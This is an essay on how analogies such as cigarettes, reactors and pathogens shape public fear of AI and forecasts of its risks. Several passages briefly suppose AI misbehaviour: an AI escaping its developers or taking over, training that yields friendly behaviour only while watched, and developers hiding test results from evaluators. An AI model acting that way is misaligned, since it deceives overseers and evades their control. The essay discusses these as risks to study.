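A meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies, is a better guide than any single experiment. Pradeep Sopory and James Dillard's 2002 meta-analysis covered experiments that compared metaphorical messages with literal ones. Metaphors were more persuasive on average, but the correlation between using a metaphor and persuading the audience was only about 0.07. A 2018 update by Stephanie Van Stee found a similarly small average effect.

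If half of all listeners end up agreeing with a speaker, a correlation of 0.07 means that 53.5% of those who hear a metaphor agree, compared with 46.5% of those who hear a literal message. A difference of seven points could decide an election or a close legislative vote, but it would not change most people's opinions. The true average effect may be smaller, because journals are more likely to publish experiments that find an effect.

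The 17-point gap in the crime experiment combines the effects of two metaphors, the beast and the virus, which move readers in opposite directions. Sopory and Dillard's average compares a metaphor with plain language. If each metaphor accounts for half of the gap, its effect is about 8.5 points, close to that average.

### Why people fear reactors more than cigarettes

Comparisons with different industries might also affect fear of AI differently, because people don't fear all dangers in proportion to the deaths they cause. From the 1970s onwards the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues studied why. In one study, people rated 81 hazards on 18 qualities, such as whether people choose to expose themselves and whether scientists understand the danger. Many of these ratings rose and fell together, and a statistical method called factor analysis reduced most of them to two dimensions:

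- **Dread.** A hazard scores high if people feel they can't control it, if it could kill many at once, and if those at risk are not those who benefit.
- **Unfamiliarity.** A hazard scores high if it is new, invisible, slow to show its effects and poorly understood.

Nuclear reactor accidents scored high on both dread and unfamiliarity. Smoking scored low on dread and was among the more familiar hazards. Commercial aviation was also familiar, but people dreaded it more than smoking. The higher a hazard scored on dread, the more strongly people wanted it to be strictly regulated.

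In an earlier study, from before the Three Mile Island accident, Slovic's team asked several groups to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk. Among those taking part were 40 members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, 30 college students and 15 experts on risk. They gave these ranks, where 1 is the riskiest:

| | League members | Students | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 1 | 1 | 20 |
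| Motor vehicles | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Smoking | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Commercial aviation | 17 | 16 | 16 |
| X-rays | 22 | 17 | 7 |

The experts' risk ratings closely followed the number of deaths a year, with a correlation of about 0.9, compared with 0.5 to 0.6 for the other groups. The League members and students ranked nuclear power as the greatest risk on the list, even though they gave it the lowest estimate of deaths in an average year, because many of them expected a disaster one day. A person can likewise fear AI without believing that it kills many people now, and pointing out the low number of deaths so far would not answer that fear.

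People didn't dread cigarettes, but they knew smoking was dangerous and ranked it high among risks. Comparing AI to smoking therefore need not make AI seem safe.

If a comparison moves AI towards the position of its source case, one would expect the effects below. They are inferences from Slovic's findings, which no study in this section tests directly:

| Comparison | Position of the source case | Expected effect on opinion about AI |
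|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | High dread, unfamiliar | More fear of a catastrophe and more support for strict rules |
| Smoking | Low dread, familiar | AI seems harmful, but as something that users choose; less fear of a catastrophe |
| Aviation | Some dread, familiar | AI seems dangerous but possible to control |
| Sport | Mostly low dread, familiar | Less fear, because athletes accept the risk |

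There are good reasons to doubt these predictions. Many people may already see AI as uncontrollable and poorly understood, in which case a comparison with reactors would add little. Someone who hears AI compared to cigarettes may also think of companies that lie to their customers, as Gentner's theory would predict, and never consider whether smoking is voluntary. That listener could want stricter rules for AI without dreading it more. Finally, Slovic's dimensions predict a hazard's average rating much better than they predict how one person's fear differs from another's.

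### What Americans compare AI with

Cheng and colleagues asked Americans for their own comparisons. Between May 2023 and August 2024 they recruited 12,933 people, about a thousand in each of 12 months, and asked each for the best metaphor for how AI works. They excluded answers that looked as if ChatGPT had written them. A computer program sorted the remaining 11,790 metaphors by meaning, and the researchers combined the results into 20 categories. These are some of them:

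| Category | Share of answers | Example of the idea |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | 10% | A calculator or a Swiss Army knife |
| Brain | 10% | An external brain that helps to solve problems |
| Search engine | 9% | Google with the answers already picked out |
| Assistant | 8% | An employee who is reliable most of the time |
| Child | 4% | A learner that absorbs what is around it |
| God | 1% | An all-knowing presence |
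| Thief | 0.5% | A plagiarist who also takes people's jobs |

None of the 20 categories is about cigarettes, nuclear power, aircraft or sport, which suggests that few people think of those comparisons unprompted when they consider the technology itself. This doesn't show that Americans reject the comparisons, because the question was about how AI works, not how AI companies behave.

Over the period, the share of metaphors that portrayed AI as human-like rose by 34%. Cheng and colleagues also used a language model to score each metaphor for warmth, meaning friendliness and good intentions, and for competence. Average warmth rose by 41%, while competence fell by 8%. People more often described AI as a friend or teacher and less often as a computer.

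Participants then answered questions about their trust in AI and their willingness to use it. People who compared AI to a brain or a god trusted it more, and the 57 people who compared it to a thief trusted it less. But the categories predicted trust only weakly. Together, age, gender, ethnicity, the date and how often someone used AI explained 12% of the differences in trust between people. Adding the 20 categories explained another 3%, and adding the scores for warmth, competence and human-likeness explained another 6%. For willingness to use AI, the figures were 10%, 2% and 5%.

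The link between metaphors and trust could arise in at least three ways. Thinking of AI as a thief might make someone distrust it. Someone who already distrusts AI might choose an unflattering metaphor. Or one experience might cause both, as when an illustrator finds copies of her work in an image generator. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't separate these possibilities. *Metaphors for AI*, a Making Science Public blog post that surveys this research, nevertheless treats their findings as evidence of how people can manipulate trust with metaphors. To show that, researchers would have to randomly assign people different metaphors and compare their trust afterwards.

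Politicians' metaphors for AI seem to differ from the public's. *UK Compass*, a report by the consultancy Diffusion based on a December 2025 survey of 2,911 British adults, reports that the public likens AI to brains, machines, monsters and fakes, while politicians and other elites prefer journeys, races and war. The elites most often compared AI to a journey, but this comparison made up only 2.3% of the public's descriptions. Diffusion concludes that persuasion that starts from policymakers' metaphors never reaches the public. The survey doesn't establish this, since a comparison can persuade people who wouldn't have thought of it themselves. In the same survey, 85% wanted stronger laws to make AI safe, so most Britons evidently don't need politicians' metaphors to want regulation.

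### Experiments on how people describe AI

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned people different descriptions of AI in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* They analysed answers from 815 Americans, who gave their views on AI before and after reading seven or eight pages about it. Some read that nobody fully understands how AI models "think and make the decisions they do", while others read that nobody understands the mechanisms behind the models. They made similar changes to texts about systems that recommend films and products.

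The human-like wording made little or no difference to opinions about who is responsible for harm, whether AI will replace workers, or whether AI is good for society. This matters because critics of such wording often assume that it misleads the public. However, a single reading is a weak test of wording that people see every day for years, and Hou and colleagues say that repeated exposure might have an effect.

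Another 97 of the participants read articles about catastrophic dangers from AI, including a warning that AI might soon rival the power of nuclear weapons. Afterwards they had a more negative view of AI's effect on society. Their answers were about 147,000 times as likely if opinion had changed as if it had not. This ratio, called a Bayes factor, is overwhelming evidence of a change, but it does not measure the size of the change. The results were inconclusive on whether humans might lose control of AI, although one would expect such articles to affect opinion on that question.

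These readers also became less confident in safety testing, but they all answered one set of questions about it before the reading and a different set afterwards, so harder questions in the second survey might explain part of the change. More importantly, the comparison with nuclear weapons was one sentence in several pages of warnings, so the experiment cannot show what the comparison contributed. The experiment also did not measure support for regulation.

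A different message test suggests that the most dreaded danger may not be the most persuasive. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested several themes on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the greatest potential to mobilise them, and messages about human extinction had the least, in every demographic group. Extinction should score as high for dread as any danger on Slovic's scale, but people may find it too remote to act on or too unpleasant to think about. If the same is true of comparisons, likening AI to a nuclear catastrophe could frighten people without prompting them to act.

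*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an experiment designed to compare support for proposed AI rules that differ in whether they favour safety or innovation, and in whether a government or a private firm developed them. One hypothesis is that people who see AI as a risk to society will prefer safety more strongly than people who see it as an opportunity. The experiment varies the rules but not how people think about AI, so a result supporting this hypothesis would show only a correlation.

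None of these studies gave some people the cigarette comparison and others the reactor comparison and then asked what rules they wanted. Such an experiment would be simple, but it would need about 800 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of seven points, the size that the meta-analysis suggests. Testing cigarettes, reactors, aircraft and sport against a plain description would therefore take about 4,000 people. Every version should also state the same facts. Otherwise the cigarette version might change opinions because it mentions hidden documents, rather than because it compares AI to smoking.

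### Analogies in the Vietnam decisions

Participants in these experiments have nothing at stake, so officials deciding on a war might think more carefully than they do. The political scientist Yuen Foong Khong studied such officials in *Analogies at War* (1992), a book on the American decisions in 1965 to escalate the war in Vietnam.

Khong examined declassified records and interviewed former officials, and found that they used analogies in private as well as in public, above all the analogy with the Korean War. This is evidence against the sceptics' view that officials choose a policy for other reasons and then look for a precedent to justify it. If the sceptics were right, analogies should be common in speeches and rare in secret meetings, and they should not help to explain the details of what officials decided.

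The Korean analogy also fits the details of the policy. In 1950 the United States stopped a communist invasion of South Korea, but China entered the war after American troops advanced towards its border. Somebody who took Korea as a model would expect intervention in Vietnam to succeed, but would avoid attacking the North so hard that China joined in. President Lyndon Johnson sent ground troops and increased the bombing gradually, although some advisers wanted heavier attacks at once. The lesson of Munich, that aggressors must be resisted, could explain his decision to fight but not his gradual approach.

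George Ball, a senior official, challenged the comparison between Korea and Vietnam. He pointed out that South Korea had a stable government and faced an open invasion, whereas South Vietnam's governments kept falling and the war was partly a rebellion. Ball thought France's defeat in Vietnam in 1954 was the better precedent. His colleagues heard these objections and kept to their policy, which suggests that even a good criticism of an analogy may not stop people from relying on it.

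Khong makes a strong case that officials used historical analogies for more than rhetoric. But using an analogy in private doesn't prove that it caused a decision, because officials also have to persuade one another, and minutes record only what they said. Johnson also feared that a larger war would endanger his social programmes at home, which gave him a reason to escalate gradually even if nobody had mentioned Korea. Ball preferred the precedent in which the Western power lost. He may have opposed the war because of that precedent, or chosen the precedent because he already opposed the war.

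Khong's evidence comes from people with real power, but it leaves uncertain whether analogies led them to their policies or were chosen afterwards to justify them. Gilovich's experiment avoids this problem because he decided which reminders each student received. Together, the two studies make it likely that analogies sometimes influence policy, but they don't show how often.

It is also unclear whether analogies influence decisions about AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of academic work, finds that scholars compare AI with nuclear technology for several purposes that don't require the two to be similar. For instance, a comparison can help raise a question even if its author doesn't expect the answer to be the same. The heads of AI companies mostly make their comparisons in interviews and essays, where readers can't tell whether an analogy guided a decision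 or was chosen later to defend it. Internal memos written before the decisions would be better evidence, but few are public.

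## Judging an uncertain risk from past cases

Psychologists can measure how much a comparison changes people's opinions. Judging whether people overreacted also requires an estimate of how much their opinions should have changed, which a short formula gives for a single analogy.

Take the argument from cigarettes. Suppose the cigarette companies misled the public because they profited from seeming safe and could keep their own findings secret. Let r be the probability that AI developers share that cause, and let b be the probability that they mislead the public for some other reason if they don't. If the cause always produces the outcome, the probability that AI developers mislead the public is

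P = r + (1 − r)b.

If b is 10%, someone who thinks r is 0.2 should put P at 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 28%, while someone who thinks r is 0.8 should put it at 82%. The two may agree about everything the cigarette companies did and still disagree about r. More tobacco documents therefore won't bring their estimates closer together, but evidence on whether AI developers can keep a bad test result secret might.

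If r is zero, the estimate is still b. A critic who shows that AI developers are nothing like cigarette companies removes one reason for suspicion but doesn't affect the others.

People can also easily mistake b for what a listener believed before hearing the analogy. Most people who distrust AI developers have already noticed that the companies profit from seeming safe, so their earlier opinion includes some value of r. The analogy should change their estimate only to the extent that it changes r. If it raises r from 0.15 to 0.2, the estimate rises from 23.5% to 28%, a much smaller increase than most speakers hope for.

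The assumption that the cause guarantees the outcome is too strong for companies, because plenty of firms could profit from a lie and don't tell it. If the cause produces the outcome with probability c, the formula becomes

P = rc + (1 − r)b.

With c at 50% and b still at 10%, the estimate is 18% if r is 0.2 and 42% if r is 0.8. If c were equal to b, the estimate would be 10% whatever r was, so the likeness to cigarette companies would be irrelevant.

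Speakers often add further examples, such as oil companies, to the cigarette analogy. The oil example should hardly raise r, because oil and cigarette companies misled the public for much the same reason, and if that reason is missing from AI, neither analogy holds. It does help estimate c, because it shows the same cause producing the same outcome again.

### Counting outcomes

A single past case can't show how often a cause produces a given outcome, so people need to count many cases. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman learned this when he helped write a curriculum for Israeli high schools. Each team member wrote down an estimate of how long the work would take, and the estimates ranged from 18 to 30 months. Someone then asked the team's curriculum expert how long similar teams had needed from the same stage. He recalled that about 40% had given up and that none of the others had finished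 in under seven years. He also thought the present team was slightly weaker than average. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later, but schools rarely used the curriculum.

Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid choices and bold forecasts*, blame such mistakes on a tendency to treat every problem as unique. People who take the "inside view" forecast from the details of their plan, which makes them too optimistic. People who take the "outside view" ask what happened in similar cases. The expert knew both answers but gave the outside view only when asked.

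Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, describes how to take the outside view systematically, a method called reference-class forecasting:

1. Find a reference class of similar past projects, broad enough for statistics but narrow enough to be comparable.
2. Work out how the results in that class were distributed.
3. Decide where the new project belongs in the distribution.

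The British government adopted the method for large transport projects in 2004. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) reports that officials add 15% to the estimated cost of a road if they accept a 50% risk of overspending, and 32% if they accept only a 20% risk. For a railway, they add 40% if they accept a 50% risk.

The method also helps when forecasters are dishonest. Railway projects in Britain and America often compete for government grants, which rewards promoters for low estimates. A study of 234 transport projects found that deliberately slanted forecasts were a main cause of error in 25% of the rail projects and none of the road projects. Weather forecasters, by contrast, gain nothing from a false forecast and find out the next day whether they were right. An AI developer that estimates the chance that its own model will cause a catastrophe has a financial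 interest in the answer and gets almost no feedback, so its estimate deserves less weight than a weather forecast even if its staff are honest.

### Which class does AI belong to?

Every case belongs to many classes, and the frequency of an outcome can differ greatly between them. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. It arises even in transport planning, where a guided busway, on which buses run along a concrete track, resembles both a road and a railway. If the estimated cost is £100 million, the choice between these classes changes the recommended budget by £25 million.

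The investor Michael Mauboussin gives an example from horse racing in *The Outside View*. In 2008 a horse named Big Brown had won the first two of the three races in the American Triple Crown. Before 1950 nearly 90% of horses in that position had won the third, but since then only three out of 20 had. Mauboussin had reason to prefer the later figure, because more good foals and larger fields had probably made the third race harder to win. Big Brown finished last. The outside view, which judges a case by how similar ones turned out, therefore needs a theory of how things work to decide which past cases are similar enough to use.

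AI fits at least three classes mentioned in arguments about its risks. Nobody seems to have counted the disasters in all three, so the numbers in this table are invented to show how the choice of class matters. A "disaster" here is a single event that kills more than a thousand people.

| Reference class | Why AI might belong to it | Invented count of disasters | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous technologies, such as reactors and chemical plants | Many experts fear a catastrophe | 6 in 20 technologies | 30% |
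| New consumer products, such as microwave ovens and mobile phones | Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots | 2 in 200 products | 1% |
| Industries whose own members warned of disaster | The heads of AI companies do so | 1 in 10 industries | 10% |

Suppose an analogy would make such a disaster certain if it held, and somebody gives it an r of 0.2. With these base rates as b, the estimate is 44% for dangerous technologies, 21% for consumer products and 28% for industries that warned about themselves. People who argue about the analogy may not notice that they also disagree about which class of past cases to use.

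It is hard to find real cases of industries that warned about themselves, but genetic engineering comes close. In 1974 leading biologists asked their colleagues to suspend some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and in 1975 they agreed on safety rules at Asilomar in California. No disaster followed, either because the danger was smaller than they feared or because the rules worked. We can't tell which from a simple count of disasters. A low base rate of disaster among such industries would therefore be a poor reason to ignore a warning, since heeding earlier warnings may have prevented some disasters.

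A base rate can also become outdated when its cause changes. According to *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, there has been only one fatal bioterrorist attack since the 1980s, the anthrax letters of 2001. That is roughly one in 40 years, or 2.5% a year. A chatbot that taught terrorists the necessary skills could make this rate useless if attacks are rare because few terrorists have those skills, but the rate might hardly change if attacks are rare because few terrorists want to use germs. The count alone doesn't show which explanation is right. The article announces a sequel on how the gap between written instructions and real laboratory work limits AI's ability to help somebody build a biological weapon.

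### Tests of forecasting by analogy

Some researchers have tested whether a disciplined use of analogies improves forecasts. Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, asked experts to predict the decisions that people had made in eight real conflicts. In their method, an expert lists analogies, rates how similar each is to the target, and matches its outcome to one of the possible outcomes of the conflict. An administrator then derives the forecast from these answers, so an expert can't list five cases and afterwards ignore them. The results were as follows:

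| Forecasters | Correct forecasts |
|---|---|
| Experts using unaided judgement | 32% |
| Experts using structured analogies | 46% |
| Those who thought of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest | 60% |

Random guesses would have been right a little over a quarter of the time, so the unaided experts hardly did better than chance. Working together did not help them.

The improvement from 32% to 46% is encouraging but uncertain. Individual experts made only about 60 forecasts with the method and 96 without it, so the margin of error on the 14-point difference is about 16 points either way. The 60% figure needs even more caution, because experts who could think of two analogies and had lived through one may simply have known more about the conflict. In related work by Green, students who role-played the conflicts were right 62% of the time.

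The method also depends on an honest choice of cases. Green and Armstrong later applied it to warnings about global warming. They collected 26 earlier alarms and concluded that every alarming forecast had been false. Their instructions sensibly called for searching the literature, asking experts with different viewpoints for analogies, and screening the answers against fixed criteria. The statistician Andrew Gelman liked the general approach but called the execution "disturbingly flawed" in *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles* (2013). Scientists who warned about smoking and asbestos were right, so a list on which no alarm came true must either omit those warnings or misjudge them. Using the list to dismiss warnings about AI would repeat the error.

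Investors and film producers can check their forecasts against many more cases. *Robust analogizing and the outside view* (Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer, 2012) reports that private-equity investors did better with a reference class than with a few familiar analogies. McKinsey Quarterly's *Bias Busters* describes an experiment in which a private-equity team expected a return of about 50% on an investment, then found that this was more than double the return on the most similar investments. The head of a film studio told McKinsey that he typically forecast revenue from one earlier film, and never from more than two.

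For films, Lovallo and his co-authors tested a compromise between a single analogy and a plain average, in which similar cases count for more. Suppose three earlier films earned $100 million, $60 million and $20 million, and a producer rates their similarity to the new one at 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. The weighted forecast is

(0.8 × 100 + 0.5 × 60 + 0.2 × 20) / (0.8 + 0.5 + 0.2) = $76 million,

compared with a plain average of $60 million. Forecasts made in this way were more accurate than those of regression models, which estimate revenue from a fixed set of features. The ratings matter, though. A producer who wants to make the film can always decide that it closely resembles the hit.

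Space missions are closer to AI because each is unusual. Litsiou, Polychronakis and Karami, in *Relative performance of judgemental methods for forecasting the success of megaprojects*, asked 55 people with some expertise to predict whether a mission to another planet would meet its objectives. The mission had already taken place, but the description disguised it. People who used a looser version of structured analogies were more accurate than those who relied on judgement alone, and groups that pooled their analogies did better still. This contradicts Green and Armstrong's finding that collaboration didn't help. One mission is too little evidence to settle the disagreement, and this one had precedents, since other probes had already gone to other planets.

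### When nothing similar has happened

The conflicts, investments, films and space missions all resembled earlier cases, and researchers could look up their outcomes. The tests therefore support using analogies for questions about how people and companies behave, such as whether rivals will keep a voluntary agreement or a firm will hide a bad result. AI developers are companies, and many companies have faced those choices. The tests offer much less support for using analogies to estimate whether a superintelligent AI would escape human control, because no expert has direct experience of anything like it and no researcher has been able to test a forecast of it.

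Flyvbjerg concedes that the outside view may miss outcomes that "lie outside all historical precedents", and that a reference class is harder to choose for an unfamiliar technology. McKinsey Quarterly is bolder and recommends the motto "nothing new under the sun". It cites the music company EMI, which entered the market for medical scanners in the 1970s and lost it to rivals with better sales networks. Although the scanner was new, companies already had experience selling machines to hospitals. The example is a good reason to break a new problem into parts, since some parts will have precedents, but it does not show that all of them will.

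If an event has never happened in past cases, that doesn't show its probability is zero. A rule from the mathematician Laplace estimates the chance of an event in the next case as (s + 1)/(n + 2), where s is how often it has happened in n cases. The rule gives 20% if the event never happened in three cases and about 0.3% if it never happened in 300. Advanced AI could be the fourth case in one class or the 301st in another, so the estimate again depends on which class is chosen.

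The risk of human extinction is also harder to judge from past cases, because only survivors can examine the record. Historians would find no past human extinctions whether the risk had been tiny or large, so this clean record is weaker evidence of safety than a clean record for lifts would be.

*The Outside View's Domain*, a satirical dialogue, mocks people who apply a reference class too broadly. Plato argues that since waking follows sleep, life must follow death. When his companion objects that death and sleep differ, Plato accuses him of taking the inside view. This is a fair criticism of anyone who cites students' late homework as evidence about AI, but it doesn't justify trusting a detailed story instead. A step-by-step scenario in which an AI escapes from its developers is an inside view, and so is a developer's plan for preventing it.

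### The case against analogies

If no reference class fits, perhaps people should stop comparing AI with other things. The AI researcher Matthew Barnett came close to recommending this in 2024. He collected ten comparisons from discussions of AI risk. In two of them, Geoffrey Hinton likened an AI takeover to a nuclear war, in which everybody loses, and Joe Carlsmith likened AI to an engineered virus that is hard to contain. Barnett thinks people learn almost nothing from such comparisons about how real AI systems behave, yet come away with the impression that they have a well-supported model.

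Barnett's main complaint is that people choose analogies for the picture they evoke. Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI risk, had compared training an AI to raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when small but could tear its owner's face off as an adult. Barnett asked why she hadn't chosen a golden retriever. He accepts that the chimpanzee shows that a well-raised AI *could* turn out dangerous, but not that it probably would. He thinks analogies can help explain an idea, but he accepts them as evidence only if somebody looks for all the relevant cases, including those that evoke a picture they didn't want.

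One of several replies to Barnett was that most people need something concrete to think about, so a side that gives up analogies will lose the argument to one that doesn't. This is a reason to use analogies to persuade people, although the measured effects of metaphor are small, but it is not a reason to believe the analogies. Another reader pointed out that Barnett's own description of a future in which AI systems are "born directly into our society" makes AI sound like a child. Barnett answered that he had labelled the passage as a picture rather than an argument, but the reader was right that an unstated comparison is harder to challenge than an open one.

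The most useful suggestion was to pair each analogy with a plausible rival and explain where AI lies between them. For example, people have bred dogs for friendliness over thousands of years but have not done so with chimpanzees, which is a large part of why a grown chimpanzee is more dangerous to live with than a retriever. Comparing the two raises the question of whether training an AI selects for a friendly disposition or only for friendly behaviour while the trainer is watching. Someone who mentioned only one of the animals would probably miss that question. However, a rival analogy can't force anyone to think, as George Ball found when he offered a different precedent for Vietnam.

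Barnett also noticed that people concerned about AI objected more when he compared it to domesticated animals than when he compared it to aliens, even though people have no experience of aliens. A reader defended the alien comparison, arguing that it is less likely to make people overconfident because everyone knows they know nothing about aliens. Barnett replied that the word brings to mind something quite specific, such as a Hollywood monster bent on extermination. He is probably right, because a comparison meant to express ignorance should not suggest a particular outcome.

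### Manheim on pathogens

David Manheim's objection is narrower. In *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk*, he argues that pathogens are a poor source of lessons about AI because the two differ in most of what matters for controlling them:

- **Targets.** A pathogen attacks bodies, which change little and have evolved defences. An AI could attack computers, power grids, courts or elections, and few of these can withstand much.
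- **Countermeasures.** Health services have decades of experience with outbreaks and laboratory accidents, and an international treaty bans biological weapons. Measures against dangerous AI are mostly theoretical.
- **Standards.** Doctors and laboratories know which diseases to report and to whom. Manheim found no comparable rules for AI incidents.

The difference in standards has since narrowed, because California now requires large developers to report serious incidents. Readers also questioned Manheim's account of pathogens, noting that they can attack crops as well as people. A reader familiar with immunology doubted that anyone in the field would call it well understood. Manheim answered that immunologists at least have reliable, if expensive, ways to find out whether a vaccine works, whereas nobody can verify that an AI is safe without deploying it.

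A reader named Steve made a more basic criticism by asking whether he and Manheim were more alike or more different. They are nearly identical in a discussion of how hearts work but may have little in common in one about films, so the question has no answer until somebody says what the comparison is for. By the same reasoning, a difference between AI and pathogens can undermine a particular argument, but it can't make the analogy bad in general. As an example of a good use, Steve suggested that a speaker could point out that everyone is happy for hobbyists to invent programming languages but not viruses, and then explain why AI belongs with the viruses.

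Steve is right about the logic, and Manheim largely agreed. He accepts the specific claims that AI can spread like other technologies, such as nuclear weapons, and that the COVID-19 pandemic taught people to act early against something that grows exponentially, but he rejects the general claim that governments should regulate AI as they regulate pathogens. His remaining concern is that listeners don't carefully separate the similarities from the differences. Experiments in which the name of a hall influenced students' advice on a war suggest that he is right to worry. A speaker who says exactly which feature of the past case is supposed to apply to AI answers both Manheim's objection and Steve's.

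### Uses that don't depend on similarity

Scholars often find an analogy useful even where it fails. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, by Sophia Hatz of Uppsala University, examines 43 English-language works that draw lessons for governing AI from nuclear history. These works cover the early years of a powerful new technology, international security, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation. Hatz identifies three functions of the comparison that she thinks don't require AI and nuclear technology to be closely alike.

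One use of analogies is to supply concepts. During the Cold War, each superpower could destroy the other even after being attacked, which deterred both from attacking first. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues adapted this idea to AI as "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which countries deter one another from seeking sole control of superintelligence by threatening to sabotage the project. The comparison also helps to show how the two cases differ. Radar can detect a missile launch, but a country would need to know how far a rival's AI project had got before deciding whether to sabotage it.

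Nuclear history also provides warnings. The 1946 American plan for international control of atomic energy failed partly because the Soviet Union thought it would make American dominance permanent, so a treaty that locks in one country's lead in AI may fail too. The philosopher Toby Ord drew another warning from the Soviet spies who stole secrets from the atomic bomb project. He argues that developers should not put off safety research until just before they build very powerful AI, because rivals will probably be close behind and leave little time for it.

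Finally, the history makes radical proposals easier to discuss. After the plan of 1946, an international monopoly over AI is at least not unthinkable.

Hatz is convincing about concepts and radical proposals, since people can borrow an idea or discuss a plan without believing that AI is like uranium. She is less convincing about warnings. The failure of the 1946 plan is a lesson for AI only if a rival government would view a treaty as the Soviet Union did, and Ord's argument works only if AI secrets leak about as easily as atomic ones. Both need a shared cause, even if the technologies have little else in common, so r matters here as much as in the argument from cigarettes. The exception is finding that a nuclear policy would *not* work for AI, because what we learn in that case is that the relevant cause is missing.

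Her sample also favours the analogy. She left out works on the comparison that engaged too little with a nuclear case or made no recommendations for AI. A critic who thought the comparison worthless would have had little reason to write something she would include. The 43 works show how people use the analogy, but they can't show that it leads to good policies. Hatz also reports the worry that the nuclear age happened only once. A single case gives almost no information about c in the formula.

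### A procedure

Someone who wants to use past cases to judge a risk from AI can combine these methods as follows:

1. State the outcome precisely enough, with a deadline, that somebody could later check whether it happened.
2. List at least five source cases, including some that turned out the other way, and ask a person who disagrees with you to add more.
3. Write down in one sentence what caused the outcome in each case, and treat cases with the same cause as one argument.
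4. Look for other cases in which the cause was present, and count how often the outcome followed. This gives c.
5. Estimate b from a reference class without the cause, then try a second class to see how much the answer changes.
6. Estimate r from facts about AI, and calculate P.
7. Write down what evidence would lower r, and what would raise it.

Suppose the risk is that a frontier AI developer will be found, within five years, to have hidden a dangerous test result from its outside evaluators. Boeing, Volkswagen and the cigarette companies all hid comparable results. By contrast, nuclear operators let one another's experts inspect their plants after Three Mile Island, and pilots report their own mistakes to NASA. In the cases where companies hid results, they gained by doing so, and the people meant to check them depended on them for information.

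c should be below 100%, even though all three companies with that cause hid something, because those companies are famous for being caught. Companies that had the same opportunity and stayed honest rarely appear in histories, and companies that hid something but were never caught don't appear either. A guess of 40% for c might be reasonable, with 5% for b. If r is 0.5, the estimate is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.05, or 22.5%. These numbers are rough guesses, but stating them lets a critic dispute a specific one.

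People most often leave out the last step. Here, r would fall if evaluators could read the original test records instead of relying on what staff chose to send them, or if employees could report results to evaluators without the company's confirmation. If such changes lowered r to 0.2, the estimate would drop to 12%. It should rise again if somebody discovered that a developer had deleted records before the evaluators arrived.
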